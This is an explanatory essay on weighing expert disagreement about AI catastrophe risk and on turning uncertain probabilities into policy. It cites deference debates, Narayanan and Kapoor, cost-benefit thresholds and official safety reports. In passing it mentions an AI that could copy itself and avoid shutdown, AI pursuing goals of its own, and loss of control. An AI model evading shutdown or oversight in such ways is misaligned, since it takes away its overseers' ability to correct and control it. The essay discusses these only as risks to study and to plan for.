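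### Specialists or skilled generalists?

Tetlock and his colleagues found that specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but had no such advantage in forecasting changes to national borders. They reject the belief, which Tetlock's earlier results had encouraged, that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes. All the answers could be scored by 2022.

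The researchers also tested how much the result depended on luck. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that specialists can see further ahead when change is slow and its causes are fairly well known. This is rarely true of a new technology.

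The best-known evidence for generalists comes from the tournament that produced the superforecasters. Its questions were mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. In 2022 the research consultancy Arb reviewed the often-cited claim that the best forecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by about 30%, and found it weaker than it sounds. The analysts had traded in an internal prediction market, while Tetlock's team had combined its forecasts with a statistical formula, which may account for much of the gap. Arb found few studies that compared skilled generalists and specialists fairly, and those studies showed no clear overall winner.

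### Experts outside their field

In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne called it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgement in a field where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who made claims about vitamin C that medical researchers rejected. Trespassers know enough to feel confident but often too little to notice what they are missing. Ballantyne thought they should usually be much less confident unless they can show that their skills apply in the other field.

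He recognised that some questions belong to several fields. One example is whether AI will put most accountants out of work by 2035. A computer scientist can judge whether AI will be able to do the work, an economist can judge whether firms would then replace their accountants, and a skilled forecaster can turn these judgements into careful probabilities. Anyone who answers the whole question alone is trespassing in at least one field. Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong in this way.

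A reader can ask each expert only about the part of the question that the expert knows, then combine the answers. If computer scientists think there is an 80% chance that AI will be able to do accountants' work in time, and economists think there is a 25% chance that firms will replace most accountants if it can, the chance of both is 20%. The two estimates have to refer to the same kind of system, because an economist who imagines better spreadsheet software will give a lower figure than one who imagines a system that can work like a human colleague without tiring.

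Catastrophic risk is harder to divide up, because no established field studies how people might control machines more capable than themselves. AI safety researchers come closest, but few people go into that work without already being worried.

### When peers disagree

A related dispute in philosophy is about what two experts should do when they find they disagree. Philosophers call two people peers on a question if their evidence is equally good and they are equally good at judging it.

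In 2007, David Christensen asked readers to imagine two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually right, but this time one calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. Christensen thought each should become much less confident and take the other's answer about as seriously as their own. Adam Elga defended a similar rule the same year, now known as the equal weight view. Under this view, if one engineer gives a design an 80% chance of working and her peer gives it 20%, both should end up near 50%.

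Thomas Kelly objected that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two engineers started with. Suppose the test results do support 80%, so the first engineer has read them correctly and the second has made a mistake. Under the equal weight view, both should still move to the same estimate. Kelly thought they should follow their total evidence, which includes both the test results and the peer's disagreement, so the first engineer should move less than the second. Christensen's side can reply that both engineers feel they read the results correctly, so neither can use that feeling to decide who made the mistake.

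Kelly's advice is hard for an outsider to follow, because they can't read the test results. If the two engineers really are peers, the outsider can't do better than to give their opinions equal weight.

But it is often unclear who is a peer. Elga noted that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each can take the other's answers as signs of poor judgement. Similarly, experts who are worried about AI and those who are sceptical disagree about which historical cases resemble it and whether theoretical arguments are good evidence, so each side has reasons to rate the other's judgement lower. An outsider who adopts one side's standards for good judgement therefore already favours that side.

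### How far to defer on AI

At a conference of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, Lewis and Habryka (2018) debated how far people should defer to experts. Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, argued that people should believe what an ideal consensus of the relevant experts would say, and give their own impression of the arguments no more weight than that of anyone else equally well informed. He thought the movement should defer to established experts more than it did.

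Oliver Habryka agreed with much of this in principle but thought that people who tried it would often go wrong. They first have to decide who the experts are, and different groups can favor different answers, as theologians, philosophers and philosophers of religion do on whether God exists. Lewis admitted that people can adjust their definition of an expert to get the answer they want, but he still thought deferring to experts was usually safer than relying on one's own judgment. Habryka also worried about cascades, in which everyone copies everyone else and hardly anybody looks at the evidence.

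Habryka and Lewis differed most over general reasoning skill. On whether cold fusion is possible, Habryka would be torn between trusting an average physicist and trusting a superforecaster who had studied the question for a week. Lewis was more doubtful that such skill carries over to every subject, since being very good at chess doesn't make anyone very good at Go. He agreed that deferring means following superforecasters where they have the better record, regardless of the experts' status.

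In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, applied the track-record test to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed many of the early arguments that AI could kill everyone and thinks it very probably will. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had made dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity, probably within about a decade. Garfinkel thought this record at least cancelled out the extra weight Yudkowsky might deserve for his long study of the subject, so people should not trust his risk estimates more than those of other established researchers.

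Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked, a weakness they share with lists of famous scientific blunders. One defender compared Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast to a bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that few teenagers found an organization because of their essays, and that the forecast closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI.

Another critic replied that anyone who proposes original ideas will have a mixed record. Researchers with fewer visible mistakes have often just made fewer bold claims, so a reader who penalizes every visible mistake will end up trusting people who never say anything original. This critic thought the main reason to defer to someone is to learn which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been unusually good at finding those.

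Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was an original thinker but said that this was a separate question. By 2022 the people Garfinkel was writing for already took AI risk seriously, and they needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%. A pioneer may reach a view early because he understands the evidence first, or because he is quick to become confident. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to support his overall conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. His distinction still seems right to me, because finding an important danger before anyone else is good evidence of imagination but much weaker evidence that someone's probability estimates are well calibrated.

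Experts can make the cascades that worried Habryka less likely by giving two figures, one based on the arguments alone and one that also accounts for everyone else's views.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI development. Some readers thought the letter deserved extra trust because its signers were arguing against their own interests, as a drug company does when it criticises its own drug. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, and slower development could make those shares less valuable. Others said such warnings advertise the product, since only a powerful technology could be so dangerous, or favour established companies, since rules that slow everyone down make it harder for new firms to catch up.

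The advertising theory is a better explanation for claims about AI's power than for a request for ways to slow it down, because a company that slows down has less to sell. The theory about incumbents is harder to dismiss, since a slowdown that applied to everyone could protect the leaders' position. It implies that employees of the leading companies should be more willing to sign than employees of companies that are behind. Whether former employees who have sold their shares sign would also be informative, because they have less to gain either way.

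Even if every signature is sincere, the letter is weaker evidence than 1,100 independent warnings would be. The signatories read the same research and talk to each other, and many of them probably joined AI companies because they already expected AI to become very powerful. The number of signatures also means little without knowing how many colleagues saw the letter and declined to sign. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 2% could sign as readily as someone who thinks it is 50%, so the letter is little help in choosing between experts' estimates. It is better evidence that many people close to the work want the option of slowing down.

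Sandman advises anyone who wants to persuade sceptics to pick an expert who leans towards the sceptics' side. By the same reasoning, a warning from a researcher who had long called AI harmless would be stronger evidence for an outsider than another signature from someone who was already worried. Reassurance would likewise be stronger evidence if it came from a researcher known for worrying.

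## What should be done when experts on AI still disagree?

Governments have to decide what to do about advanced AI while experts put the chance that it causes a catastrophe anywhere from below 1% to 99%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these numbers. They object to a government restricting what people may do, for example by limiting open releases of AI models, because of a figure that nobody can justify to the people affected. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity.

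### The case against using the probabilities

Most estimates of risk come from comparable past cases. A car insurer, for example, uses the accident records of similar drivers. Choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for insurance. For human extinction through AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI, or whether people would lose control of it.

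A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can use them to work out how often much larger ones should happen. AI has no equivalent theory. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. Even an exact figure would not show whether people could control human-level AI.

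A forecaster could also cite a good record as a reason for trust. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record isn't enough to tell whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

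The test is much easier if both forecasters answer the same questions, because luck then affects them almost equally. By the same reasoning, about 80,000 questions would be enough, or roughly 800 if every event had a true chance below 1%. About four of those 800 events would happen, while the second forecaster would expect eight. Researchers could therefore catch someone who habitually exaggerates small risks. But the lack of comparable cases is the stronger part of the argument, because the risk from AI may be nothing like the other 800 events, and researchers still wouldn't know whether that person exaggerates it.

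Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because of who chooses to study AI. They set aside possible reasons for underestimates because they think those who want to restrict other people's freedom bear the burden of proof. This is a view about legitimate government, and no forecasting result could confirm or refute it. Someone who thinks companies need permission before exposing the public to a serious risk would put the burden on the companies.

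### Every choice implies a probability

The usual reply is that a government that refuses to state a probability still has to choose, and its choice makes sense only if the probability is on one side of some line. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk of a loss *L*. If the loss has probability *p*, the precaution saves *p* × *r* × *L* on average, so it is worth its cost when:

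*p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*)

A precaution that costs 1 unit and removes a fifth of the risk of losing 1,000 units is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%. If the loss is only 100 units, the probability has to be above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. The table applies both thresholds to two groups of experts, who put the risk at 25% and 0.1%, and to two ways of pooling their estimates.

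| Estimate | Average saving, loss of 1,000 | Worth 1 unit? | Average saving, loss of 100 | Worth 1 unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group: 25% | 50 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Sceptical group: 0.1% | 0.2 | No | 0.02 | No |
| Mean: 12.6% | 25 | Yes | 2.5 | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds: 1.8% | 3.6 | Yes | 0.36 | No |

These two pooling rules lead the government to the same policy for the larger loss, although one result is seven times the other, but to different policies for the smaller loss. Raising the pooled odds to the power 1.5 gave 0.25%, which is too low to justify the precaution in either case. A government that rejects the precaution when the loss is 1,000 is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%, even if it never states a number.

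This doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor. If the loss is a million units, the threshold falls to five in a million, and if someone counts every life that might ever be lived, it falls almost to zero. Nearly any precaution then seems worthwhile, whatever the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of God existing makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. The calculation is more useful when the loss has a limit and the government compares the precaution with other ways of spending the money.

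The calculation also needs a value for *r*, the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *r* may be as hard to estimate as the risk itself. If the precaution removes 2% of the risk instead of 20%, the threshold for the larger loss rises from 0.5% to 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If they are right, *r* is negative, and a higher risk makes the restriction a worse idea. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

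### Measures that both sides would support

The sceptics in the example would accept the precaution against the larger loss if it cost less than 0.2 units instead of 1. They would also accept it at the full cost if it had other benefits worth more than 0.8 units. If those benefits were worth the whole cost, the precaution would make sense even if the risk were zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this last kind, which do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader who objected to their essay wanted such policies to also help if the risk is high. A policy can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, encouraging companies to release their most powerful models openly might be good if the risk is negligible, because more people would benefit from them, but terrible if the models are dangerous, because nobody can recall them.

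Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring gradual change, as earlier technologies did, while *AI 2027* predicts faster change. Despite this disagreement, the two sides published a joint article in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI should not control critical systems on its own, that developers should be transparent, and that independent auditors should check their work. They also agreed that governments should be able to track AI progress and that nobody should let AI improve itself without monitoring.

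People can support these measures for different reasons. One person may want to keep AI from running a power grid unsupervised because it makes ordinary mistakes, and another because it might pursue goals of its own. An audit could find either problem.

Experts who agree on a list of measures may still disagree about how far each one should go. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may want auditors to have the power to block a release, while someone who puts it at 0.1% may want them only to publish a report. The more drastic measures remain in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy interventions.

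Precautions can also do harm that is easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back defensive uses of AI, and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make. Sarma and colleagues therefore favour investments that would be useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as government staff who understand the technology and can test it.

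### Waiting for science, or preparing for several futures

Some people think policy should rest on established science and treat speculative claims separately. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence defends this distinction, although its author is very worried about AI. The author compares science to a court, which rejects rumours even when they are true, and suspects that relaxing the standard would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than careful AI rules.

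The same author thinks this caution has a serious chance of getting us killed. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much warming carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, 94 years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Arrhenius is a memorable example because he was right, and many speculative warnings have been wrong. But his case shows that scientists can take decades to agree on a correct argument.

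AI can change faster than researchers can study it. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A later attempt to study newer tools broke down because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI. Planned Obsolescence still expresses hope for a scientific consensus in time, since fast progress also produces new evidence quickly.

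A government can make a plan on much weaker evidence than it would require for a ban. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios, as military planners do when they prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. For AI, this would mean writing plans for several possible futures, including one in which AGI arrives within a few years, and deciding in advance which signs would be reason to reconsider. Suggested signs include an AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own and AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

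The right moment to act depends on the problem. An AI that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security concern as soon as it exists, even if it isn't for sale. Governments can wait for evidence of job losses before they expand support for workers, but they need to prepare the laws and the budget years earlier in case the losses come suddenly.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against letting these signs trigger an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that researchers expected to stay hard for years, and policy did not change dramatically. It is hard to know in advance what a given result will mean. One compromise is a rule that requires officials to review the plan within, say, 60 days of a sign but lets them decide how to respond.

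The threshold example can help officials choose which signs to watch for. By Bayes' rule, the group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would reach the 0.5% threshold after seeing evidence about five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. It would need evidence about 53 times as likely to reach the 5% threshold. The group at 25% would fall below 5% after seeing evidence about six times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is, and below 0.5% after seeing evidence about 66 times as likely.

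In the 2023 debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1% if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. That rise would change the sceptic's advice about the larger loss but not the smaller one. A sign that would change nobody's advice is a poor trigger for action, even if it interests researchers.

### How official reports describe disagreement

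*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the main international assessment of AI risks. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Narayanan as senior advisers and Kapoor as one of the writers. It aims to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report makes no policy recommendations.

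The report tells governments that expert opinion "varies greatly" on loss of control, where AI operates outside anyone's control and people can't easily regain it. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention given how severe they would be. The report gives no probability for them. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it.

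This explains the disagreement without favouring a side, but it omits how many experts hold each view. "Some experts" and "others" could describe an even split or a lopsided one. The report could have given survey results, but it would have needed to explain who answered and what the question meant.

Bengio and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and call all four plausible without ranking them. But they do report forecasts of the chance that six years' worth of progress will happen in two. The median AI forecasting expert put it at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. They give the two figures separately, so readers can see which group is more sceptical.

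Even a careful report can go out of date quickly. This one, published in February 2026, said that AI could complete software tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and that it could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 if the trend continued. In May 2026, METR reported a result of about three hours.

The IPCC has a more formal system. In guidance prepared in 2010, it asks authors to rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, according to the evidence and how well it agrees. Where they can, authors also state how likely an outcome is, using words with fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "unlikely" means 33% or less.

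Reports on AI would be more useful if they stated confidence separately from likelihood. A report could say that experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, but that confidence in this figure is very low because the evidence is weak and experts disagree. A government would then know not to treat it like a 5% chance calculated from thousands of past cases.

The IPCC's words for likelihood suit AI less well. "Unlikely" covers estimates of both 25% and 0.1%, although the thresholds of 0.5% and 5% lie between them. The scale has narrower terms for low probabilities, but "exceptionally unlikely" still covers everything from 0 to 1%. For a rare and very harmful event, differences within that range can determine whether a precaution is worthwhile.

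Probabilities can also mislead, because people disagree about what counts as a low one. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. Anyone who reports a probability should therefore also explain what it would mean for a particular decision.

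### Observations that would separate the camps

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about self-improvement. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that an intelligence explosion will begin within 2 to 10 years. If none has begun by the mid-2030s, the group will have been wrong about the question it considers most important.

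The share of AI research that AI does could provide evidence sooner, but Sarma and colleagues explain why it could mislead. Progress may be getting harder, so companies may need more automation just to keep up their current pace. An observer would therefore also need to know whether results are coming faster. The best data are inside the companies, so Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share them with regulators or an independent body.

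Another useful test is whether AI models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle problems unlike anything in their training data. Success would support those who think current methods are enough, and failure would support those who expect AGI to need a new approach. The economic evidence is harder to interpret, because small effects on national productivity could mean either that AI will change the economy slowly or that it is still at an early stage, as electricity was for decades before it produced measurable gains.

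Questions with deadlines and clear rules make it harder for either side to reinterpret its predictions afterwards. But the answer to an easily checked question can still be of little use to a government. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040, under a definition that relied on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had few implications for policy, because exam results don't show whether AI can do people's jobs.

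They support forecasts of economic effects and of AI's performance on realistic work. They might disagree with *AI 2027* about whether an independent audit will find, by the end of 2030, that AI has made research at a leading company at least five times faster. Both sides should agree on how to measure the speedup before anyone knows the answer.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate, and the industry later planned its research around that trend. Moore called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as Sarma and colleagues recount. Predictions that AGI is near may similarly attract money and researchers, bringing it nearer.

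A warning can make the event it predicts less likely. If a forecast of a 25% chance of catastrophe persuades a government to remove a fifth of the risk, the chance falls to 20%. If no catastrophe happens, some people will say the forecaster was wrong, although the warning may have helped. Experts' estimates can also differ because one expert assumes governments will respond and another assumes they won't.

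Asking for two forecasts, one with a proposed measure and one without it, reduces this problem. A government also needs the difference between them to decide on the measure, since a single estimate of 20% doesn't show whether it would help. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no clear "no precautions" case to compare with, because companies already try to make their products controllable. A forecaster can address this by specifying the comparison, for instance by estimating the risk under current laws and then under the same laws with compulsory independent audits.
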